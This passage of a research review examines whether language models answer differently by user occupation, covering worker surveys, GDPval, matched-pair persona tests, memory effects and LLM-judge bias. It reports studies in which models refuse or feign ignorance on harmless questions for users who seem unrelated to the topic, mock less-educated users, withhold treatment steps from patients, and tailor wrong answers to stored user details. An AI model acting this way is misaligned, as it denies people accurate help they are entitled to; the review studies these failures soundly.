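where $T$ is the task's length in minutes. A negative $\beta$ means that workers accept fewer answers to longer tasks. For all families together, $\alpha$ is 1.02 and $\beta$ is −0.27, which gives an acceptance rate of about 70% for a five-minute task and 57% for an eight-hour one. Acceptance falls fastest with length in personal care and in architecture and engineering. In half of the families there was no detectable effect, but the estimates for law and repair are too imprecise to rule out an effect of average size.

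Task length explains only some of the differences between families. Legal tasks take about twice as long as repair tasks on average, which would account for about 2 points of the 19-point gap in acceptance, based on the formula for all families. Computing tasks take about six times as long as production tasks, which might account for 5 of the 12 points between those families.

### GDPval: comparison with an expert's work

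GDPval instead compares a model's work with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI paid professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn real work into tasks and to supply their own finished versions. Other experts from the same occupation then saw the model's and the professional's versions, unlabeled, and chose the better one. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Pairs of experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons.

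The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, chose the occupations with the largest total pay in which at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Welders are not included, and the closest occupation on the list is supervisor of production workers.

In the original September 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. The nearest equivalent to a win or tie in the MIT survey is therefore a rating of 8 or more, although a professional with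 14 years' experience is harder to match than an average worker.

Scores have since risen a good deal, and the highest on Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* was 79.9% in August 2026. Scores from different pages may not be directly comparable because, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes, the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

#### Results for the 44 occupations

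*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about how much useful work a model does for the energy it consumes, gives a newer score for every GDPval occupation. The researchers ran GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on the 220 public tasks and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, instead of experts to judge the results. In a check on 32 tasks, experts agreed with 23 of Gemini's decisions.

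GLM 5.2 won or tied 128 of the 220 comparisons, or 58%. It won or tied all five tasks for administrative services managers, medical and health services managers, recreation workers and securities sales agents. It won or tied only one of five for registered nurses, order clerks, producers and directors, and two kinds of supervisor. Its rate was 60% for lawyers and pharmacists, and 80% for software developers and nurse practitioners.

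These differences look large, but each occupation has only five tasks. The table compares the results with what chance would produce if GLM 5.2 had the same 58% success rate in every occupation.

| Wins or ties out of five | Occupations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two columns are almost the same. The results are not good evidence that GLM 5.2 is better at some of these occupations than others, though it may well be. When the model did each task a second time, the judge reached a different verdict on 22% of them.

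The results for nurse practitioners show how unstable such findings can be. When Krishnan and colleagues compared ORQA with GDPval, models won less than a quarter of the comparisons for nurse practitioners, whereas GLM 5.2 won or tied four out of five. The models, the judges and the treatment of ties all differed, so it is impossible to say which caused the change.

Even when occupations are grouped into families, a score can depend mostly on a few tasks. Zeinali and colleagues weight each occupation partly by employment, so GLM 5.2's score of 28.2% for healthcare practitioners depends mostly on the five tasks for registered nurses. The 95% interval for that score runs from 8% to 63%. An unweighted average of the three healthcare occupations would be 53%.

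Zeinali and colleagues also describe *GDPWorks*, a set of 83 new tasks from the data company Snorkel AI. It adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, bringing the total to 80. Its tasks have a median expert time of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval's, and typically include six reference files instead of one. Zeinali and colleagues have not yet published scores for these tasks. GDPWorks has little more than two tasks for each new occupation, so it will widen coverage but won't give reliable scores for single occupations.

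### Why do the worker ratings disagree with ORQA?

The table shows the three families for which Krishnan and colleagues give ORQA scores for leading models. All figures are percentages.

| Job family | ORQA, correct from memory | MIT survey, accepted | GDPval, wins or ties for GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 78–80 | 64.9 | 28.2 |
| Office and administrative support | 36–43 | 63.9 | 38.1 |
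| Installation, maintenance and repair | 44–46 | 69.0 | Not covered |

These families rank differently in the survey and ORQA, and the differences between them are also smaller in the survey. Their acceptance rates are within about 5 points of each other, while their ORQA scores are up to 44 points apart.

Some of the disagreement may come from chance in ORQA. Its repair score is based on only 13 questions from four occupations, and leading models got about six of the questions right. The 95% interval for that score runs from roughly 19% to 75%, so the models' true performance on repair could easily be average. Healthcare's lead over office support is based on more questions and is harder to attribute to chance. The disagreement has at least four other possible explanations.

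#### Different models

The survey used models released between June 2023 and August 2025, while the best ORQA scores come from newer ones. Newer models should do better, so the age difference can't explain why repair scored so much lower in ORQA, unless models had failed to improve at repair as they did elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues found instead that acceptance rose by similar amounts in most job families between the 2023–24 models and the 2025 models.

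Both teams recorded results for each model separately, so they could settle this with fairly little work by comparing the job families using only models of the same age and size. On the present evidence, the choice of models is the least likely of the four explanations.

#### Selection of tasks

The survey used GPT-4 to keep only tasks that a language model was likely to help with, so it favours work that models can do. This probably affects manual jobs most. A repair technician's hardest problems may involve listening to an engine or finding a loose connection, which the survey leaves out. The remaining tasks might include writing estimates, service records and instructions to customers.

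The examples may also be easier for manual jobs. Mertens and colleagues told GPT-5 to match each example to the usual education and training for the occupation. For manual and vocational jobs, it had to use plain, practical language and avoid complex terms and scientific detail that the work would not normally require. This makes the examples more realistic, but an engineer's example is then likely to be more demanding than a mechanic's. A higher acceptance rate for mechanics would therefore be weak evidence that models serve them better.

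Raters reported how difficult each task was, so the researchers could compare families on tasks of similar reported difficulty, but they have not published that comparison. Even that comparison could be unreliable, because a mechanic and an engineer might mean different things by "difficult".

ORQA has its own selection effects because it draws only on official guidance, so the two tests may measure different parts of the same job.

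#### Recall of rules and acceptable writing

ORQA gives no credit for a nearly correct figure, whereas the survey's tasks supply the facts and require a piece of writing. The waiter example includes every price and tax rate, so the task requires arithmetic but no knowledge of local tax law. If models have learned fewer rules about repair than about medicine, supplying the facts would remove much of repair's disadvantage.

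Some evidence supports this explanation, since models did much better on ORQA with web search and on Epstein's clinical questions with the text of the rule. Krishnan and colleagues could test it further by publishing the results with web search for each job family. If search helped much more in repair and office support than in healthcare, poor recall would be a likely cause of the gap.

Workers also respond to how an answer is presented. In one survey example, the task was to write a hotel's weekend staff schedule within a limit of 760 hours. A worker found one model's answer confusing. It included a claim that the schedule met the limit, but no total. The listed shifts add up to 402 hours, so the claim was true, but a manager would have had to add them up to check. The better answer gave a total and showed each person's hours. A multiple-choice test can't detect this difference in usefulness.

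The opposite error is more worrying. A worker who doesn't remember an exposure limit may accept a well-written answer that gets it wrong. Mertens and colleagues did not have anyone check the accepted answers against official sources, so it is unclear how often this happened. Acceptance is good evidence that an answer looks usable to someone who knows the job, but weaker evidence that every fact in it is right.

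#### Different standards among graders

Lawyers may be harder to please than mechanics, but the survey can't test this because each worker rated answers only for an occupation in which they had experience. A low acceptance rate for law could mean that models are bad at legal work, that the legal examples were hard, or that people with legal experience give low ratings to most things.

GDPval offers limited evidence on whether strict grading explains law's acceptance rate, the lowest in the survey. Its graders compare a model's work with a human professional's, so a strict grader should be equally strict about both. In the results that Krishnan and colleagues used, models won at least half of the comparisons for lawyers. GLM 5.2 won or tied 60% of its comparisons for lawyers, close to its average for all occupations. Law therefore does not stand out when models' work is compared with a human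 lawyer's.

This pattern could arise because lawyers are strict graders, because legal tasks are hard for models and lawyers alike, or because the two tests used different kinds of legal work. GLM 5.2's score is also based on only five tasks, graded by a model. With so little evidence, we can't tell how much of law's low acceptance rate comes from how lawyers grade.

Professions can have their own standards, so adjusting for raters' age, education and income would not remove differences in strictness between occupations. Researchers could test for these differences directly by having lawyers and mechanics rate the same answers to a task both do, such as explaining a delay to a client. If the lawyers gave lower ratings on average, the gap would be a first estimate of how much stricter they are.

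## Does stating a job title change the answer to the same question?

Comparisons between occupations are hard to interpret because lawyers and mechanics ask different questions and may grade the answers differently. A matched-pair test avoids both problems by sending the same question twice and changing only the user's stated job. In these tests, a stated role can change an answer's length, technical level and completeness. Descriptions of the user, many of which include a job, have also affected whether models answered factual questions correctly, but nobody seems to have repeated those tests on the leading models of 2026.

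### How a matched-pair test works

A researcher could send the welder's question about failed bend tests in three versions, one with no job, one that adds "I am a welder" and one that adds "I am an accountant". The wording of the question, the model and its settings stay the same. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses this design for age, gender and nationality, placing one line about the user directly before an unchanged task. If the answers differ consistently over many questions and repeated runs, the added line must be the cause.

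The researcher can then compare correctness, depth, reading level and refusals. A more correct answer is clearly better, but differences in the other measures are harder to judge because some of them help the user. A nurse asking about a drug may want infusion rates, while a patient may want to know when to take it. Adapting the answer in this way is useful as long as both versions give the same maximum dose and the patient's keeps the important warnings. Similarly, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Who's Asking?* that a model may adjust its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same.

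A test of job titles needs at least two jobs as well as a version with no job stated. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five open models. The user gave no identity or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user, 259 for patients and 268 for both physicians and researchers. The difference between physicians and patients was not statistically significant. Because answers were longer for every stated identity, comparing only the physician with the anonymous user would have wrongly attributed the extra length to being a doctor.

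Sadi and colleagues had planned to score how complete the answers were but counted words instead, so it is unclear whether the extra text helped. They also found that claiming expertise did not make models drop safety warnings. Models included a warning in 90.8% of answers to safety questions for the anonymous user, 94.4% for physicians and 89.6% for researchers. The figure for patients was 99.2%, but the models may have been responding to the mention of medication, because the patient's line was "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even before questions about ladders.

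A related mistake is to change the user's writing style along with their job. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells 1,000 medical exam questions in different patients' voices and reports that models are less accurate when the patient describes the case. If a test gave the doctor clipped medical notes and the patient chatty prose, it couldn't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the style. The study's retellings also differed in more than voice, since the more personal versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and most added some relevant detail.

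### Does the user's job affect whether the answer is right?

The test by Akpinar and colleagues comes closest to answering this. They placed a short description of the user before questions from five factual datasets and scored six models' answers. Some descriptions fitted someone likely to ask the question, while others were unrelated to it and chosen at random from a large collection. Many mention a job, but usually with other details, as in "An aspiring shipbroker eager to learn about the factors influencing maritime trade".

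The clearest effect was on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No description | Related user | Unrelated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
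| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

All six models did significantly worse when the user seemed to have no connection with the subject. The effect was much weaker on other tests. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, only Claude 3 Sonnet did significantly worse, falling from 87.6% to 60.0%. No model's score changed significantly on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Much of the loss seems to have come from models declining to answer. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it didn't know, though it had answered correctly without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model correctly named the Danube as the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge, but would not answer when the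 user was described as an orthodontist. Another treated a retiree's question about research on Parkinson's disease as a request for medical advice and recommended asking a professional. Such caution may explain why answers to biomedical questions got worse so consistently.

For occupations, the results suggest that the risk is greatest when people ask about something outside their work. A welder asking about a child's medicine, for example, resembles the unrelated user. Descriptions related to the question significantly raised accuracy on PubMedQA in three of the six models, but the job may not be the cause. The model under test wrote these descriptions for each question, and they could contain hints. One description, written for a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, mentions German universities.

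Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's seniority, which had small and inconsistent effects. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.7% for senior experts and 30.3% for beginners; on GPQA, it scored 51.3% and 51.7%. The user's attitude mattered far more. On SimpleQA, the model scored 31.5% with no user description, 16.0% for a sceptical user and 14.5% for a gullible one. A job description that implies scepticism, such as a fact-checker's, could therefore affect accuracy because of the implied attitude rather than the occupation.

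All these scores come from tests that used a safeguard, an instruction telling the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. An unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original value without the safeguard and by 0.3% with it. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the safeguard reduced the change only from 89% to 58%. Whether a stated job matters may therefore depend as much on the instructions a company gives its chatbot as on the model.

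Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave open models only a title, as in "You are talking to a [role]", and asked 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. They used 162 roles, 112 of them occupations. In other prompts, they assigned the role to the model itself. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having none. Most made no significant difference, and a few made answers worse. The analysis of individual roles combines both kinds of prompt, so it does not isolate the effect of the listener's job, though a large effect on these questions seems unlikely. Multiple-choice questions also give a model less opportunity to leave out something useful than open-ended questions do.

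### Biographies that describe less education

Three models became less accurate when a user's biography suggested less education, according to the Help Net Security article *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*. The article reports on *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which studies education, English proficiency and country of origin but does not vary the job by itself.

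"LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users" tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions: 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which covers science exams. In the main experiment, each question came with a short biography of the user, and the biographies differed in more than schooling. One described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. Another described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who repairs old cars and writes "schoolin'" and "fishin'". If a model does worse for Jimmy, the cause could be his education, his dialect or his lack of a scientific career.

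Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison, using pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
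| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude 3 Opus matches the headline result. It was less accurate for less educated users on both tests, with the largest drop when the user was also Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant change. Llama did much worse on SciQ with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the biography itself seems to have disrupted it. On TruthfulQA, however, most of the biographies improved Llama's score.

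Refusals followed a similar pattern. In the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, 3.0% from less educated Americans, and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

Claude may have given some of these replies because it took the user's biography as a role to play. When the user was Alexei, from a Russian village, Claude answered a question about investing with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", apparently speaking as Alexei. The prompt makes this mistake easy because it puts the biography before the question without explaining why it is there. If this happened often, some of the lost accuracy came from Claude impersonating the user rather than treating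 the user as less able. The user gets a bad answer either way, but the two causes would need different fixes.

### What models tell doctors but leave out for patients

Tests using medical cases show more clearly how a stated role affects the content of an answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 19 mental health cases, from the viewpoints of a clinician, a caregiver and the person the case is about. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, including several released in 2026.

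One case concerned binge-eating disorder, for which lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. When the user asked what the model would recommend, the drug appeared in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the user asked about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. Models therefore usually named the drug when patients asked about medication but often left it out when they asked the more general question.

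In a separate task, models rated the suitability of treatments from −3 to +3. The 20 models in this task that never suggested the drug to patients unprompted gave it similar ratings whoever asked, averaging 2.0 in the clinician's version and 2.2 in the patient's. The difference in their recommendations is therefore hard to attribute to a gap in knowledge.

Whether this is good service is debatable. Lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant that poses significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and a patient's own description may not be enough to rule these conditions out. A clinician who asks the question has presumably ruled them out already. But a patient who never hears of the drug cannot ask a doctor about it. A cautious answer could name it, explain the risk and leave the dose to the doctor. When models did mention it to patients and caregivers, they mostly took this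 approach, giving a dose in 4 of 265 mentions and referring to a prescriber in 191.

The clinician and patient prompts also differed in more than the stated role. The clinician wrote in the style of a medical chart and the patient in hurried, misspelled prose. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, but the patient's named it in only seven. Naming the diagnosis could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of being a clinician. Flathers and colleagues also had no answer key, so they could report what the models recommended but not whether the advice was right.

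*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) does score what answers leave out. It presents the same clinical case as a question from either a physician or a layperson. In one example, a model gives a doctor a schedule for reducing a drug dose safely but refuses to give it to a patient. When the needed step conflicted with models' safety training, answers to laypeople included it 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to physicians. The comparison covered 22 scenarios and five models, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026). This gap is better evidence of harmful omission than a difference in length or tone would be.

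A professional title does not always get a fuller answer. Three of the four small models tested by Kucherenko and colleagues refused more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. A model may treat "physician" as a reason to help and "defence lawyer" as a sign that the request involves crime. Evaluations therefore need to measure the effect of a stated job title separately for each occupation.

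### What changes inside the model

A stated job title might change a model's estimate of the user without visibly changing its answer. Fuentes and Mueller tried to measure both the estimate and the answer. They chose 20 of the most common occupations in US labour statistics and had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each, divided equally between people with 0, 2, 10 and 20 years of experience. They added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a developer" and sampled five answers to each question, or 10,000 answers per version of the user. The models answering the questions were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

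#### Measuring the model's estimate of expertise

As a model reads text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers called activations. Fuentes and Mueller recorded these for sentences from a supposed expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from a supposed novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations within each set and subtracted one average from the other to get an expertise vector:

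$$\mathbf{e} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{novice}}$$

To score a prompt $C$, they took the activations $\mathbf{h}_C$ at its last token (word or part of a word) and measured how far they lie in the direction of this vector:

$$E(C) = \mathbf{h}_C \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}$$

A higher score means that the activations look more like those for an expert. For the answers, they used a reading level $L$, the average of the Flesch–Kincaid grade level $F$ and the Dale–Chall score $D$:

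$$F = 0.39\,w + 11.8\,b - 15.59$$

$$D = 15.79\,d + 0.0496\,w$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + D)$$

Here $w$ is the average number of words per sentence, $b$ is the average number of syllables per word and $d$ is the share of difficult words, meaning those not on a list of words familiar to American fourth-grade pupils. To check that the measure tracks how hard a text is to read, Fuentes and Mueller applied it to articles rewritten for learners of English. Its average rose from 8.80 for the elementary versions to 9.99 for the intermediate ones and 10.69 for the advanced ones.

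#### What moved the estimate and the answers

For each question, Fuentes and Mueller compared the relevant job with three jobs from other fields. The relevant job gave a higher internal expertise score in nearly all 20 professions. For example, a question about code scored higher if the user was a developer than if the user worked in an unrelated field. They report this comparison only for the internal score, so it does not show whether developers got different answers from other users.

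To test whether the vector affects what a model writes, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was working:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{e}$$

Pushing towards expertise raised the reading level and pushing away lowered it, by amounts that varied between occupations. This is good evidence that the direction influences the writing. But we can infer little from it about how much a job title affects the writing, because the push was very strong, at five times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences ($\alpha = 5$).

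The vector also affected models' decisions about whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise and 24.8% when pushed away from it. Llama's decisions also changed when it was pushed, but without a push, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The vector may therefore not measure the same thing in every task.

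Fuentes and Mueller were mainly interested in traits that should not affect competence. A user's race or gender changed the internal expertise score in some models but had little effect on reading level. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In most professions, users who said they had a high income got text at a higher reading level than users who said they had a low income. Stating a relevant job generally reduced differences in the internal score in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

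These results may not apply to current chatbots. The models are small and date from 2024, and every prompt followed one of a few fixed templates. The researchers also limited answers to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, and many of their published examples stop mid-sentence. They would have missed any difference in depth that appeared later in an answer.

Reading level does not measure correctness, so the study also cannot show that any occupation got worse answers. However, it shows that testing only the model's answers could miss a change in how the model represents the user.

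### Jobs stored in a chatbot's memory

Users increasingly do not have to state their job each time. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes how the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude extract facts about users and apply them to later conversations. A job is an obvious fact to store, and the instructions for extracting memories in *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects answer variety, list occupation first among the user's background details. If a welder mentions the trade once, a chatbot may therefore apply it to later questions about tax or medicine. This is close to the unrelated-user condition that reduced accuracy on PubMedQA.

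There is evidence that stored information about a user can make a model's answers worse. *When Personalization Misleads* reports that personal details can lead a model to answer factual questions wrongly, in ways that suit the user. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories interfere with how models interpret a request. Their method for selecting which memories to use resolved 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. Memory may also affect emotional reasoning, which *The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines.

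However, no published test appears to change only the job title in a chatbot's memory and score whether the answers are correct. Akpinar and colleagues put the description right before the question, where a model is more likely to treat it as relevant, so their results are a doubtful substitute. The missing test would be fairly simple. Researchers would set up accounts with memories that differ only in occupation, then send each the same questions from inside and outside that occupation.

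### Telling the model to play an expert

"I am a welder" describes the user, while "You are an expert welder" gives the model a role to play. *Position is Power* (2025) makes the same distinction between "The user is a concerned mother" and "You are a concerned mother", and notes that researchers have studied the first kind of instruction much less. Studies of expert roles therefore can't show whether a welder gets worse answers than a programmer.

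*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this evidence is mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the role could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert role it tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. On open-ended tasks, long expert roles improved scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding and maths. A role may help a model produce the expected style without helping it recall facts.

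Models can also confuse the two kinds of prompt. In 35 of the 2,000 cases that Akpinar and colleagues examined, the model adopted the identity of the person asking. One was the orthodontist's question about the Danube, to which the model replied that, as an orthodontist, it knew only about dentistry. A matched-pair test should therefore make clear that the job belongs to the user, and researchers should read a sample of the answers to check that the model treated the job that way.

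Adding missing details to a question is probably a more reliable way for a worker to get a better answer than adding a role. The job title "welder", for example, does not specify how thick the plate is. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from factual questions, the share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time.

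## Can a language model grade answers fairly across occupations?

Comparing occupations can mean grading thousands of answers, so many researchers use an LLM judge. Judges can tell to some extent which of two answers workers would prefer, but they can accept far more or far fewer answers as good enough to use than workers do. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) had 33 judge configurations score the same set of answers. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. It is less clear whether judges are harsher on some occupations than on others, because the workers' averages for single occupations are too noisy to check this well.

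### Why researchers use LLM judges

Grading by practitioners is slow and expensive. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task for each model. Each comparison took over an hour, which comes to about 2,000 hours of professional time per model for the 220 public tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts on 65.7% of comparisons, about 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other, though it did less well on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. The earlier *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found a wider gap. In mental health, an LLM judge agreed with experts on 60% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 72%. In dietetics, the figures were 64% and 75%.

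### How a judge can create skew

A judge with a respectable average can still be unfair to particular occupations. Suppose that a share $p_o$ of a model's answers for occupation $o$ is good enough. The judge wrongly accepts a share $\alpha_o$ of the bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\beta_o$ of the good ones. Its acceptance rate for that occupation is then off by

$$b_o = \alpha_o(1-p_o) - \beta_o\,p_o$$

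and the gap it reports between two occupations is off by the difference between their values of $b_o$. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this for comparisons between prompts, but the algebra is the same for occupations.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to programmers are good enough, and so are 60% of its answers to welders. A language model judge accepts 10% of the bad answers in both fields. It rejects 10% of the good programming answers but 30% of the good welding answers, perhaps because correct welding advice is less familiar to it. The judge will report acceptance rates of 58% for programmers and 46% for welders, a 12-point gap even though the answers are equally good. With equal numbers of answers from each field, its verdicts would still be correct 84% of the time.

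Errors that are equally common in every occupation shrink the real gaps between occupations. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones in every field, a true gap of 20 percentage points in acceptance rates will appear as 16. Even a judge that marks every answer one point too low can distort a comparison. In the MIT survey, it would reject every answer that workers rated 7, the lowest acceptable score, so acceptance rates would fall most in occupations with a large share of 7s.

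Some evidence suggests that judges' errors vary with the material. In one of Crayton's tests, an automatic scorer did well overall (an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Each prompt had only 48 answers, so chance could explain that range. On a larger set of matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer and 2.3 using a second language model.

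*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares school subjects, which are a rough proxy for occupations. It measures a judge by $J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the judge's two error rates. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma 4 31B judged another model's answers, $J$ was 0.642 in maths and 0.181 in biology. There is plenty of text about biology, so a judge may well be weaker still in sheet metal work.

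Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found more reassuring results when 12 models graded 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, while differences in their strictness from one essay topic to another accounted for only 1.0%. But all eight topics used the same marking rules and asked for the same kind of writing, so they differ much less than occupations do.

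### Agreement on order, score level and occupation averages

Lyu and Thompson, who also worked on the MIT survey, built a test of judges called O\*NET-Bench from 45,796 of the survey's ratings, each by someone with experience in the occupation. They set aside 4,501 ratings for testing, with tasks and workers that appear nowhere else in the data. They tested judges based on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and a small Qwen model, with different instructions and examples. Some judges scored one answer at a time, and others scored all the answers to a task together. Some configurations used a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on workers' ratings.

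The audit distinguishes between a judge's agreement with workers on order, score level and occupation averages. A judge agrees on order if it prefers the same answer in a pair as the worker. It agrees on score level if its scores are as high and as spread out as the workers', so that it accepts a similar share of answers. It agrees on occupation averages if it gives high average scores to the same occupations as the workers do.

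Lyu and Thompson illustrate the difference with a worker who has paralegal experience and rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so the judge would get a perfect score on any measure based on ranking. But the worker accepts three of the five summaries and the judge accepts none. If the judge scored only paralegals' answers too low and matched the workers' scores for mechanics, paralegals would appear badly served even though the judge had ranked every answer correctly.

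Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 similar cases in the real data. In each one, a judge ranked the answers within each of two tasks in the same order as the workers did, but disagreed with them about which task had the better answers on average.

### How the judges did

The best judge with near-complete results ordered 65.8% of pairs as the workers did, compared with 50% for guessing. Lyu and Thompson compared it with a simple statistical model that uses only the word frequencies in an answer. After training on 36,649 other ratings, this model reached 64.3% without being given the occupation. The judge may have relied on something better than word frequency, but its agreement with the workers is weak evidence that it understood the work.

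The table shows selected results as percentages. The last two columns cover 307 occupations and are about whether a grader accepts more than half of an occupation's answers.

| Grader | Pairs in workers' order | Answers accepted | Occupations with most answers accepted | Occupations where this verdict differs from workers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 61.1 | 68.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 68.4 |
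| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 78.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one answer at a time | 59.6 | 89.8 | 97.4 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, answers together | 65.8 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Rule that accepts everything | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 31.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the Qwen model that scored one answer at a time ranked answers almost equally well, but Opus accepted 3.0% of them and the Qwen model accepted 89.8%. Of the 33 judges, 29 gave lower scores on average than the workers did. Opus scored answers 3.23 points lower on the nine-point scale. Its lower scores may reflect errors that workers missed, but nobody checked the answers independently, so the audit can't show who was right.

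Checking a judge's average score would not have caught all of these problems. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', the smallest difference of any judge, yet its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than theirs. Its scores clustered near the acceptance threshold, so a small shift moved many answers across it.

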